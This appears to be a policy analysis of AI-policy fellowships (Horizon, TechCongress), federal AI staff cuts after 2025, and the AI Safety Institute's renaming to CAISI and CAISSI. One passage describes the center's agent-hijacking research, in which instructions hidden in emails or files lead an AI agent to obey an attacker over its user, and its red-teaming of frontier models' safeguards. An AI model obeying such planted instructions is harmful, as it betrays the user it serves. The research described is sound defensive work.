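The filings show that Open Philanthropy's donors paid for specialists to work close to the people who write laws, and roughly what that cost, but not whether the fellows influenced decisions. Donors hear mostly about the fellows' careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, cites Horizon's record of placing every fellow and the fellows' plans to stay in public service. These claims are about whether fellows work in government, rather than what they change there. To connect a fellow with a decision, as the Washington Examiner tried to do for export controls in 2025, a reporter needs drafts, emails or a colleague willing to explain how the office reached its decision.

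## What the programs' own records show about fellows' careers

In the call for its 2027 class, which Binghamton University reposted in July 2026, Horizon tells applicants that over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. Few published statistics are as directly relevant to whether the fellows of 2023 are still in Washington. But Horizon's count includes think tank jobs, so it doesn't show how many alumni work in government. Tracking named fellows from job to job gives a better idea, though public biographies provide limited information.

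### The size of the programs

Horizon's first two classes had 15 and 20 fellows, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, an Effective Altruism Forum post inviting applications for the third. *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, says the institute had placed more than 80 fellows by January 2026 and was preparing 35 more, its largest class so far. Subtracting the first two classes leaves more than 45 fellows for 2024 and 2025 together.

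TechCongress has placed 123 people over ten years. It lists its fellows by name and office up to June 2023, so those fellows can be counted by year.

| Year | Horizon fellows | TechCongress placements |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | none | 2 |
| 2017 | none | 4 |
| 2018 | none | 7 |
| 2019 | none | 10 |
| 2020 | none | 16 |
| 2021 | none | 16 |
| 2022 | 15 | 20 |
| 2023 | 20 | 20 by June |
| 2024–25 | more than 45 | no yearly count |
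| 2026 | 35 | 15 |

The TechCongress column includes its "scholars" and four people in a separate digital service program in 2020, and one person appears in it twice. TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) gives a goal of 24 fellows for the whole of 2023, so TechCongress was probably a little larger than Horizon that year. In 2026 Horizon's class was more than twice the size of TechCongress's, but Horizon also sends fellows to agencies and think tanks, so the gap inside Congress is smaller and may not exist.

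Horizon also cites a larger figure, over 150 "transitions," but it covers all of its programs, including career advice and recruitment help for people who were never fellows. In the January 2026 advertisement, Horizon said its events, advising and headhunting had supported more than 1,000 people and contributed to "many dozens" of job changes. It also said that the fellowship had helped "100+" experts and that "more than 80" fellows had been placed. The 100+ figure probably includes some of the 35 people who were still in training, so the 80 is a better starting point for estimating how many Horizon fellows have worked in Washington.

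### What the retention figures measure

*2026 Horizon Fellowship*, an advertisement from 2025, reported that more than 90 percent of Horizon's alumni had full-time roles and that 100 percent had gone on to policy, public service or graduate study. The 2026 call for the 2027 class uses the narrower category, which excludes graduate study, so its figure of over 90 percent is not a decline from 100 percent.

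Even the narrower category does not measure the share of fellows who stayed in government. If all 15 members of the first class had kept the same kind of job ever since, Horizon could truthfully report that 100 percent of them worked in policy and government, although ten would be at think tanks.

The rate also depends on who counts as an alumnus. Horizon reasonably leaves out current fellows, but it doesn't publish the number of alumni. A fellow who started in the summer of 2024 and took a second year was still a fellow until the summer of 2026. The latest figure therefore mainly covers the first two classes, plus fellows from later classes who left after one year. It is weak evidence about the large classes that Horizon has recruited since.

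It is also unclear when Horizon counts the alumni who it says "have transitioned" to full-time roles after the fellowship. The 90 percent may still include someone who took an agency job in 2023 and lost it in 2025, because that person did make the transition.

Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, reviewed the program when it had placed a little over 50 fellows. It found that everyone who had finished had stayed in "policy and public service roles," but cautioned that it was too early to judge the fellowship's effect on careers with confidence. Every fellow it interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. These answers are some evidence of what the fellows would have done otherwise, but Founders Pledge interviewed only "several" of them, and people tend to speak well of a program that paid their salary.

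A better test would be to track the applicants whom Horizon almost accepted. The more of them who went back to engineering instead of finding policy jobs anyway, the more credit the program would deserve for a retention rate of 90 percent.

Horizon's 100 percent placement rate measures how many fellows found a host at the start, not how many stayed. TechCongress publishes no retention rate. Its *Our impact* lists what fellows worked on and adds that they go on to succeed "in both the public and private sectors," a vague acknowledgment that some of them leave.

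It would help to know how many fellows from each class were on a government payroll one, two and three years after their fellowships ended. Horizon could probably produce these counts, since it has advertised for someone to survey fellows, measure outcomes and keep up ties with alumni.

### Where the class of 2022 went

Open Philanthropy published the names and first placements of all 15 fellows in the 2022 class, so one can look for them in later biographies. A partial search found later positions, or at least a departure, for seven.

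Lisa Einstein had the most prominent government career of the seven. She began as a fellow, in a temporary post paid for from outside, at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and services such as power and water from hackers. She became executive director of CISA's outside advisory committee in 2022 and CISA's senior adviser for AI in 2023. In August 2024, about two years after she started as a fellow, the agency named her its first chief AI officer.

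She resigned in February 2025, six months after her promotion. The agency still classified her as probationary, which gives federal employees less protection against dismissal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025). She had worked there for more than two years, so her time as a fellow apparently did not give her the job security of a long-serving employee. A person familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that she left voluntarily amid the changes at the agency, after declining a deferred resignation offer. CISA had been hiring about five more people for her AI team, but a government-wide freeze stopped the hiring. By May 2026 the agency had still not replaced her, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

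Krystal Jackson, who started at the think tank CSET, also worked at CISA, where she wrote protocols for evaluating AI models in critical infrastructure. She has since left government and now directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The institute's biography of her, *Krystal Jackson*, also lists work at the University of California, Berkeley, and at the Frontier Model Forum, where she helped the leading AI laboratories develop shared safety practices. None of the seven fellows is known to have joined an AI company, and Jackson's work at the Forum is the closest any of them came.

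Jackson's career shows that the date of a count can change its result. She would have been at a think tank in 2022, in government at some point after that, and at a think tank again now. A count of government staff would include her only at the second stage, but Horizon could count her as a success at all three.

Matt O'Shaughnessy moved from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to the State Department's human rights bureau, where his title was "AI Policy Fellow," according to his undated OECD profile, *Matthew O'Shaughnessy*. Horizon lets fellows change hosts for a second year, so this may have been another temporary placement. The profile does not prove that he joined the permanent staff or that he is still there.

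Two others went into universities. Jassi Pannu, a physician, joined the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2025 and is now an assistant professor, according to the center's *Jassi Pannu, MD*. The center had hosted her fellowship. Siddarth Srinivasan, previously at the Brookings Institution, describes himself on his website as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard. He works on machine learning and game theory, and his interests include public policy.

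It is harder to tell where the last two work now. Di Cooke is a non-resident fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, where she began in 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Di Cooke*. Non-resident fellows usually have their main job elsewhere. Hadrien Pouget has left the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to its page *Hadrien Pouget*, but I did not find his next job.

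Eight of the 15 remain untraced: Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, Max Katz, Joseph Keller, Shayna Korol, Julia Pan, Jess Rogers, Katarina Watney and Michael Yang. The search found no list of names for the 2023 class, so all 20 of its members are untraced too. In total, 28 of the 35 people in the two classes that were in place or had just finished when Politico published its article are untraced.

Anywhere from none to 11 of the 2022 fellows could be in government now, because the seven who were traced may not be typical of the rest. A search of public biographies tends to find people who left government and miss those who stayed. Universities and think tanks publish biographies of their researchers because they want people to read their work, but a Senate committee or a Pentagon office has no such reason. Five members of the 2022 class started in government, and four of them (Katz, Pan, Rogers and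 Watney) are among the untraced.

### Fellows who became staff

Senate Commerce Committee staff confirmed to Politico in October 2023 that the committee had hired its Horizon AI fellow, a clear case of a fellowship leading to a government job. The fellow was probably Julia Pan, the only AI fellow in the first class to go to that committee. If so, she had a government job a year after her fellowship began, though that doesn't establish where she is now.

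The Washington Examiner found two more possible conversions among the profiles on Horizon's website. One fellow had supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist, had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers them. Both received offers to continue in government. An offer shows that the office valued the fellow enough to spend its own money, but not that the fellow accepted, and nobody publishes how many offers fellows turn down.

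Some TechCongress fellows seem to have stayed in Congress by changing offices. In January 2022 Joel Burke joined the office of Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican. A May 2026 biography from Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, described a Joel Burke who led AI work for a senior senator on the Armed Services Committee. Lauren Lombardo, a fellow in the same class, started with Senator Ben Sasse of Nebraska. A recent hearing record from the U.S. House of Representatives lists a Lauren Lombardo as deputy policy director on the House Oversight Committee's majority staff. Both matches are based only on names, but a technology fellow and a technology or policy aide with the same name are quite likely to be the same person when both worked in Congress.

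If the matches are right, Burke moved from the House to the Senate and Lombardo from the Senate to the House. Someone who counted only the fellows hired by their original hosts would have recorded both as losses, even though, four years after arriving, both would now have more responsibility than they did as fellows.

Other fellows went back to what they did before. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had spent almost two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024. The dates and the office match the cohort that AAAS put together with partial funding from AI companies. In February 2026 she gave her position as special adviser on AI at Oregon State University, where she had taught before going to Washington (Wagstaff 2026, *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*). This is a good outcome under the ethics rules, which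 treat a fellowship as education, but it meant Kelly's office had to find another adviser.

### How a growing total can hide departures

Horizon's total rises every year because it counts everyone the program has ever placed, including those who have since left government. Even the number of former fellows still in government could keep rising for years while most of the 2023 fellows left, if later fellows more than replaced them.

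If 35 new fellows entered government every year, and 80 percent of the fellows and former fellows there stayed from each year to the next, about 51 percent of each class would remain after three years (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). The total number of fellows and former fellows in government each year would be 80 percent of the previous year's total, plus 35.

| Years after the first class arrived | Total in government | From the first class |
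|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 | 63 | 28 |
| 2 | 85 | 22 |
| 3 | 103 | 18 |

The total has almost tripled, while the first class has shrunk by half. Growth slows as the total rises, because 20 percent of a larger number leaves each year. It stops at 175 people, when the 20 percent who leave equal the 35 who arrive. From then on, about half of the 175 come from the three most recent classes.

If the donors stopped paying for new fellows, the total would fall from 175 to 140 after one year, 112 after two and 90, about half, after three. Each class already shrinks at this rate, but while the donors keep paying, new arrivals replace the fellows who leave.

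These estimates depend on the assumption that 80 percent of fellows stay each year, and nobody outside the programs knows the real rate. If only 60 percent stayed each year, 22 percent of a class would be left after three years, and 35 arrivals a year would sustain about 88 people instead of 175. Some of Horizon's 35 fellows would also start outside government. If the share starting in government were the same as in the first class, it would be about 12 fellows a year, which would sustain only about 58 people at 80 percent retention. Real departures are also less regular than a fixed annual rate. Many people probably leave when the fellowship ends, and those who then get a permanent job stay longer.

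Some individual offices also take fellows repeatedly. Senator Ron Wyden's office took TechCongress fellows in 2017, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2026, and Senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz have each had four. An office that keeps taking new fellows can have a technologist on hand in most years without hiring any of them. This may suit the senator, but each new fellow has to learn how the office works and won't remember why a provision was dropped from a bill three years earlier. TechCongress's current and older lists name each fellow's first office, so they show the repeated placements but not whether some of the earlier fellows are still there.

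### Changes under a Republican government

In January 2025 Republicans, who already held the House, also took control of the Senate and the White House. Horizon had worked with both parties from early on, which left it less vulnerable to this change than a program tied to one party would have been. Two of the four senators with Horizon fellows in Politico's 2023 article were Republicans. In 2025 the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows whom Horizon had placed in Republican congressional offices, including that of Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, and six in Democratic ones. Part of the Republican lead may come from the majority's larger committee staffs, so it is weak evidence that Horizon deliberately shifted toward Republicans.

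Horizon's links with conservative think tanks are more telling. Its fellows have worked at the Heritage Foundation, and its latest call lists the Foundation for American Innovation among past hosts. People have also moved between the organizations. Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, once Horizon's director of strategy and partnerships, now leads the Foundation for American Innovation's work on AI policy, according to the foundation's *Sophia Brown-Heidenreich* (2025). She had also been a fellow at Heritage. A Republican office that distrusts Horizon's original donors might still take advice from her.

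Horizon also began to help people who were not fellows. In 2025 it started a Career Accelerator, a part-time remote program that offers mentoring, training, help with job applications and grants of up to $100,000. The first two groups had more than 60 participants, and Horizon committed about $400,000 in grants to them, an average of less than $7,000 each, compared with $150,000 for a year of a standard fellow's pay and allowances. Horizon planned to take 100 to 150 or more participants and give out more than $1 million a year. It also launched the AI Policy Leadership Network for more senior staff.

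Horizon said it expanded because it wanted to move more people into AI policy and a shortage of its own staff was holding the fellowship back. It didn't cite the accelerator's advantage when agencies are cutting jobs, which is that no government office has to take anyone. Taking part in the accelerator is also weaker evidence that someone worked in government. A fellow certainly works in a policy office for a year, while a participant in a remote course might get a government job or only advice on how to apply for one.

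The party balance of TechCongress placements barely changed between 2022 and 2026. In 2022, fellows worked in the personal offices of 12 members, five of them Republicans. In 2026, four of the 10 members were Republicans. The fellows' work does differ by party. In the 2026 class, those with Republicans work on export controls, semiconductors, power for data centers and AI for national security. Those with Democrats work more on privacy, consumer protection, online safety and the future of work. They all went through the same program and orientation, so the difference supports the programs' claim that the host office sets the agenda. But it could also arise if fellows choose offices that already share their interests.

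### The House Digital Service

All of these efforts depend on individuals who may leave, but TechCongress has also helped create something more durable. In 2020 it ran a Congressional Digital Service fellowship alongside its usual program, with four fellows: Britney Lyons, Johncarlo Cerna, Alex Prokop and Leisel Bogan, who had been a fellow in Senator Warner's office the year before. A digital service builds and improves an institution's own software, so this was a different job from advising a member on technology policy.

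The temporary program led to a permanent office, the House Digital Service. By January 2022 TechCongress was placing one of its regular fellows there, Jennifer Hernandez. The House had taken over the work that the fellowship had tried out, which no longer depended on donors paying for another four people.

The House might have created a digital team without the TechCongress fellowship, because it also had a Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress. TechCongress fellows helped with that committee's recommendations too, which makes their contribution larger but even harder to separate from everyone else's.

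A permanent post is not always enough, as CISA shows. The agency itself paid Einstein as its chief AI officer, a position that President Biden's 2023 executive order had required agencies to have. President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office. Einstein resigned a few weeks later, when the title had existed at CISA for only six months, and more than a year afterwards no one else held it.

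## What happened to AI staff in federal agencies after January 2025

The change of president in January 2025 is a rough test of whether specialists stay in government after political support for their work ends. It is rough because President Trump rejected Biden's approach to AI safety but wanted agencies to use much more AI. His cuts to the federal workforce in early 2025 depended mostly on the type of job people held, rather than the subject they worked on.

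### The National AI Talent Surge

Biden's executive order of October 2023 began a government-wide drive to hire "AI and AI-enabling talent," which became known as the National AI Talent Surge. Such talent meant engineers who could build and monitor AI systems, as well as people who could train colleagues or who understood legal problems such as misuse, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). Unlike outside-funded fellows, the recruits were federal employees paid by their agencies.

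The task force in charge of the hiring surge projected 750 hires by September 2025. The White House had reported 250, about a third of that total, by October 2024, three months before Biden left office. Frazier mentions plans to hire more than 500 in the year to September 2025.

Most of the surge hires joined so late in the presidential term that they were still on probation when mass firings began in February 2025. Agencies can dismiss new federal employees much more easily during this period, and it had not ended even for those who joined in the spring of 2024. According to Brookings, about three-quarters of the federal job listings that asked for AI skills dated from before 2024, so many of the government's other AI specialists had probably finished probation by the time the firings began.

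*Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, TIME, 2025) reports that the Biden administration recruited more than 200 AI experts in its last 18 months and that most were gone by late April 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, fired many because they were on probation or had fixed-term contracts. Others lost their jobs when DOGE took over the U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology team, and when Musk closed 18F, a technology office at the General Services Administration.

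Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who joined the Biden administration in early 2024, helped hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year. In April, she estimated that about 10 percent of them, or some 25 people, still worked for the federal government. She had resigned 23 days into the new administration, so she made the estimate from outside the government, and she did not separate people who were fired from people who quit. Even if three times as many had stayed as she estimated, 70 percent of the recruits would have left.

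Few of these people worked on AI safety. Bennett's examples are staff who used AI to shorten waits at Social Security, simplify tax filing and help veterans keep track of their medical care. Quirarte's 10 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate the share of Washington's AI safety experts who stayed in government, because most of them were never in the group she described.

The firings were not a judgment on the work. On April 3, 2025, Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies to recruit people with experience in "designing, deploying, and scaling AI systems," which many of those who had just left had. Deirdre Mulligan, who had directed the National AI Initiative Office in Biden's White House, expected many specialists to think twice before taking a government job again. If she is right, the firings also discouraged some people who had never worked in government from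 joining.

### How easily each kind of job can end

The table compares the main ways in which an AI specialist can work for a federal agency.

| Form of employment | Who pays | How the job can end |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, after probation | The agency | The agency must show cause or abolish the post |
| Probationary | The agency | The agency can dismiss the employee with few formalities |
| Term | The agency | The appointment expires on a set date, and the agency may end it sooner |
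| At-will expert | The agency | The agency can end the appointment at any time |
| Outside-funded fellow | A nonprofit or other organization | The agreement expires, usually within two years, unless the agency renews it |

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* explained that probationary employees usually include people who were recently promoted, as well as those in their first year or two. This may be why CISA still classified Lisa Einstein as probationary when she resigned, six months after it had made her chief AI officer. The promotion may have made her easier to dismiss.

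An agency could also lengthen probation for people it had already hired. The National Science Foundation's contracts set it at one year, according to a union representative quoted by the American Institute of Physics. On January 20, 2025, the government's personnel office directed staff in the "excepted service," whom agencies hire outside the standard competitive process, to serve two years. The foundation then reclassified employees who thought they had finished probation as probationary, so someone with 18 months of service could lose protection against dismissal without changing jobs.

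An agency needs a reason to dismiss a permanent employee, but that protection did not help people whose whole office was closed. According to Brookings, the cuts at 18F and the Digital Service removed technologists who had spent years persuading agencies to modernize.

Outside-funded fellows had an advantage over civil servants in 2025. An agency would have saved no salary by dismissing a Horizon fellow, because Horizon was paying it. A fellow whose agency lost interest could also spend a second year in Congress or at a think tank, an option that newly fired civil servants did not have.

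Fellows lost this advantage when they accepted permanent agency jobs. Those who did so in 2024 usually started a probationary period, so they moved from posts that nobody could save money by cutting to some of the most exposed on the payroll. This is the outcome fellowship programs most want, and in most years it makes a career in government more secure, but in the winter of 2025 it probably made one less secure.

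Officials in both administrations have favored temporary service. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the government should recruit talented people for "tours of duty" in AI testing, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This is realistic because few engineers will give up a higher private salary for 20 years. But as Brookings points out, colleagues who dislike a change can wait for a fixed-term technologist to leave. This problem applies at least as much to a fellow who stays for one year.

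### Fellows in the agencies

In 2024 TechCongress, which had never worked outside Congress, tried to use a fellowship to create permanent jobs in the executive branch. It announced a one-time AI Safety Fellowship that would place specialists in agencies for 12 months, with a stipend of $190,000 a year. The Departments of Commerce, State, Homeland Security and Energy were possible hosts. An independent board would choose the fellows from applications with names removed.

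TechCongress called the fellowship a "proof of concept" and compared it to the fellowship that had led to the House Digital Service. It hoped that agencies would pay for such posts themselves once they had seen what an AI safety specialist could do. TechCongress probably had the government's AI testing center in mind as a host, since Commerce was first on its list of possible hosts and fellows would almost certainly have to work in Washington or San Francisco, where the center has its offices.

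The fellows were due to start in August or September 2024, so a full term would have ended about seven months after Trump took office. To keep one, an agency would have needed approval for a new AI safety post from leaders who had rejected Biden's AI safety agenda, in a year that had begun with a government-wide hiring freeze. The House, by contrast, controlled the money to continue the digital service it had tried out.

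TechCongress wrote its announcement before choosing any fellows, so the announcement shows what the program was meant to do, but not how many fellows took up their posts or whether any agency hired one.

Horizon's agency fellows are almost as hard to track through 2025. Einstein's resignation and the job offer to the data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security are too little evidence to estimate what share of them stayed. Horizon still offers applicants for its 2027 class an executive branch track, so that branch remained open to fellows in some form.

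### The AI Safety Institute's first crisis

The US AI Safety Institute looked more vulnerable than the technologists of the Talent Surge. It had "safety" in its name, and it had grown out of Biden's executive order, which Trump had repealed. It was also a small part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was facing cuts. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025.

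That month Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was about to fire all its probationary employees and that this would leave the institute "gutted." Fortune (2025) called the institute "effectively done for." NIST was expected to fire close to 500 of its roughly 3,400 employees.

On March 3 the Commerce Department fired 73 probationary employees at NIST. According to Axios (2025), none were technical staff, and 42 worked in offices that administer the CHIPS Act's semiconductor programs. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) confirmed both numbers but described the 42 as people hired under CHIPS Act provisions that let NIST recruit scientific and engineering experts, so some of them may have been technical staff. Neither article reports that the firings severely weakened the institute.

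The government mostly did not carry out the plan described in the February articles, which are still the ones people are likely to remember. NIST did shrink by other means. The main research account in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* fell from 2,675 positions in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, or 8 percent. The part of that account that covers AI, quantum science and biotechnology fell from 385 positions to 373, or 3 percent.

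The outcome was nearly the opposite of what the two administrations' priorities would have suggested. Most of the specialists in public services lost their jobs, even though the new government had said it wanted their skills. Over the same weeks, the institute apparently kept its technical staff despite the government's rejection of its stated purpose.

### From safety institute to CAISSI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its mandate toward national security and foreign AI, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The next month, the administration's AI Action Plan assigned the center many tasks. By the end of September 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes the president's preferred term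 for AI.

Congress kept the center's regular budget at $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop, even though the center's name changed. A $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology, spread over two years, brought the total for 2026 to about $15 million. IFP estimated that the center would need at least $84 million a year to do all its work under the Action Plan to prepare the government for advanced AI, and $26 million for a minimal version.

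For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked for $27 million, close to IFP's minimum. Its support was stronger than the amount suggests, because AI was the only program for which NIST requested an increase, and the same request proposed cutting NIST's total budget by more than half, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. The extra $16 million would pay for 34 more positions. As of November 2026, the center still had its usual $10 million a year.

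Official staff figures are of limited use because NIST's budget summary combines the center with the agency's other AI work, which had 93 positions in 2026. The center's funding allows a rough estimate of its own staff. IFP estimates that one technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and $10 million for about 29, if the center spent the money on nothing else. The center therefore probably has a few dozen staff, so losing even four or five would matter.

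The best-known of them, Paul Christiano, has stayed. He once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, and became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024, under Biden. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the news outlet Transformer, he still held that position in July 2026, and the center is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington. His job title is easy to check, but Transformer is not a neutral judge of people who work on catastrophic risk, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the former Open Philanthropy.

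### Changes of director in 2026

Turnover was much faster at the top. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center. According to Transformer, the White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign once they realized he had worked at Anthropic.

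*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's milder account. Officials said Burns was still completing his entry paperwork when the department decided not to go ahead with his appointment. In either account, his experience at a leading AI company did not protect him and may have been the reason he lost the job, even though such experience is among the best preparation for testing frontier models.

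His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on July 20 after three months, which Mitchell (2026) was first to report in *SCOOP*. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only on June 30, also became the center's acting director.

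The promised successor had not arrived by November 8, when the Associated Press published a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center still had no permanent leader, had lost staff and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that political appointees would soften findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more money and attention.

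A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration also intended to transfer three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The names of the three are not public, and the November story described only informal reporting, so it is unclear whether anyone has moved.

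Burns's removal suggests that the White House is taking control of an office it distrusts. The request for 34 more positions suggests instead that officials have realized they need people who understand frontier models and want them nearby. Both may be true, since an administration can value a team's skills and still want to decide who hears its results.

### What the center still did

The center continued much of its work throughout this period. In March 2026, a year after the predicted collapse, it had agreements with three frontier AI companies that gave it access to models before and after release, according to a presentation to NIST's advisory committee (NIST, 2026). The companies waived their usual terms of service so that the center's staff could try to break through the models' safeguards, and the center reported its findings to them in confidence.

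The center also led a task force called TRAINS, in which the Departments of Energy, War and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health tested models for national security risks. In one of its own projects, the center studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. The staff built a copy of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of invented but realistic files, and measured how often such attacks worked. They first published results in January 2025, the month of Trump's inauguration, and later built an automated system to search for stronger attacks.

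In September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, on agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. It also said that seventeen tasks under the Action Plan remained "as important as ever." The plan recommends these tasks to agencies but does not legally require them, and the companies take part voluntarily.

None of the six teams was hiring. Given the departures that the Associated Press reported, the reason was probably a shortage of money or permission rather than a full staff. The center had earlier used NIST's page *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* to invite experts to join it in several ways, including federal jobs and guest research positions. In March 2026, NIST had also asked its advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

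Outside-funded staff could fill some of the gap. IFP suggests the center borrow people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but calls this a piecemeal solution that would not be enough even for a minimal center. According to an unofficial summary on congress.wiki, a Senate bill introduced in 2026 includes security rules for temporary fellows from outside the government, so its sponsors evidently expect NIST to use them.

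The center kept its work but did not gain much say in decisions. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The center seems to have tested the model at issue a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to the president, in which the tests seem to have counted for little. This is about as direct evidence as outsiders get that experts can work in government and have little influence on its decisions.

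The UK AI Security Institute, the center's counterpart, shows what a similar office can do with more money and better connections. It says it has over 100 technical staff, according to AI Directory, and Transformer puts its total staff at more than three times the American center's. Its budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million. ABC News puts the British budget at eight times the American one and Transformer at almost six times, mostly because Transformer counts the American center's loan. The British institute can't regulate companies either, but its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable mention several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American center found. The American center shares its results with companies in confidence, which may explain some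 of that difference.

### A legacy of people or of institutions

The center could arguably be called an institutional legacy, meaning an office that keeps its functions while its staff leave. It has changed its name twice and outlasted both the order that led to its creation and every director it has had. An administration hostile to its original purpose gave it seventeen tasks and asked Congress to expand it. Lutnick changed its emphasis. The center now spends more effort on Chinese models, and none of its six teams has "safety" in its name, but it still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, which are among the catastrophic risks that worried its founders.

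Without these people, the work would survive only to the extent that newcomers could pick it up from what they left behind. Anyone with the right training can use the center's published code for testing agent hijacking and its draft guidelines on running automated evaluations. The agreements with companies would be harder to inherit. Permission to attack a model's safeguards is of little use to an office where nobody knows how to do it, and a company may share less with strangers than with researchers it trusts. It is harder still to teach someone in writing how to tell whether a low score means that a model is harmless or that the test was badly designed.

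By this standard, the legacy at the center is still mostly its people. It has a few dozen specialists, none of its teams is recruiting, and one of its most senior scientists has been there since 2024. If Christiano and ten colleagues left, the website might still list all six teams for some time.

The center's work can also continue elsewhere in government. On June 2, 2026, Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models, according to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office. The center already ran such tests, but the order made the NSA's director responsible for deciding when to share the new assessments with AI developers and researchers. If the three senior officials do go to the White House, some of the center's expertise will go with them. The government would then still have the people and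 the testing, but the center that brought them together would shrink.

That would be a reasonable outcome for national security, but it would make influence much harder to detect. Until June 2026, the center published evaluations, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, so anyone could compare its findings with what the government did next. The administration then told it to stop publishing, as Transformer also reports. Outsiders now can't tell whether a specialist's classified memo changed a White House decision or went unread.

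## What bills, letters and hiring in Congress show about influence

Process tracing is a way of finding out what caused a particular decision. A researcher starts with the finished policy and follows it back through earlier versions, noting who wrote each one, when, and at whose request. She then asks what the office would probably have done without one of those people.

Suppose a senator with a fellow in her office introduces a bill that makes AI companies report security breaches. A researcher trying to measure the fellow's influence would look for the first draft that contained the reporting rule. If the fellow wrote that draft, and the senator had never shown interest in the subject, the fellow probably made a difference. If a think tank had published the same wording two months earlier, the fellow may only have passed it on. Passing it on could still matter if nobody else in the office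 would have read the think tank's proposal.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A draft or email by the fellow contains the text | The fellow wrote it | A senior aide may have decided what it should say |
| The member or a colleague credits the fellow | The fellow contributed | People are often generous with thanks |
| The office takes a new position soon after the fellow arrives | The fellow changed the office's view | The office may have wanted a fellow because its interests had already changed |
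| The office held the position before the fellow arrived | The fellow did not cause it | The fellow may still have worked out the details |
| An outside group supplied the text | The fellow did not write it | The fellow may have recommended it |

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the fellow had shaped the bill than if she had not. Suppose someone starts out thinking the chances are even, and a draft in the fellow's name would turn up in 30 percent of the cases where a fellow shaped a bill and 3 percent of the others. Finding one would make the odds 10 to 1, a probability of 91 percent. If offices would refuse to comment in 80 percent of the cases where a fellow shaped the bill and 70 percent of the others, a refusal would raise the probability only to 53 percent. These percentages are made up, but a refusal to comment is bound to be weak evidence,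 because congressional offices rarely discuss what their aides do.

### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 the Washington Examiner tried to connect a Horizon fellow with a bill on chip exports. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted the fellow, whom the article did not name. That August, Banks introduced the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act (GAIN AI Act). It would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes.

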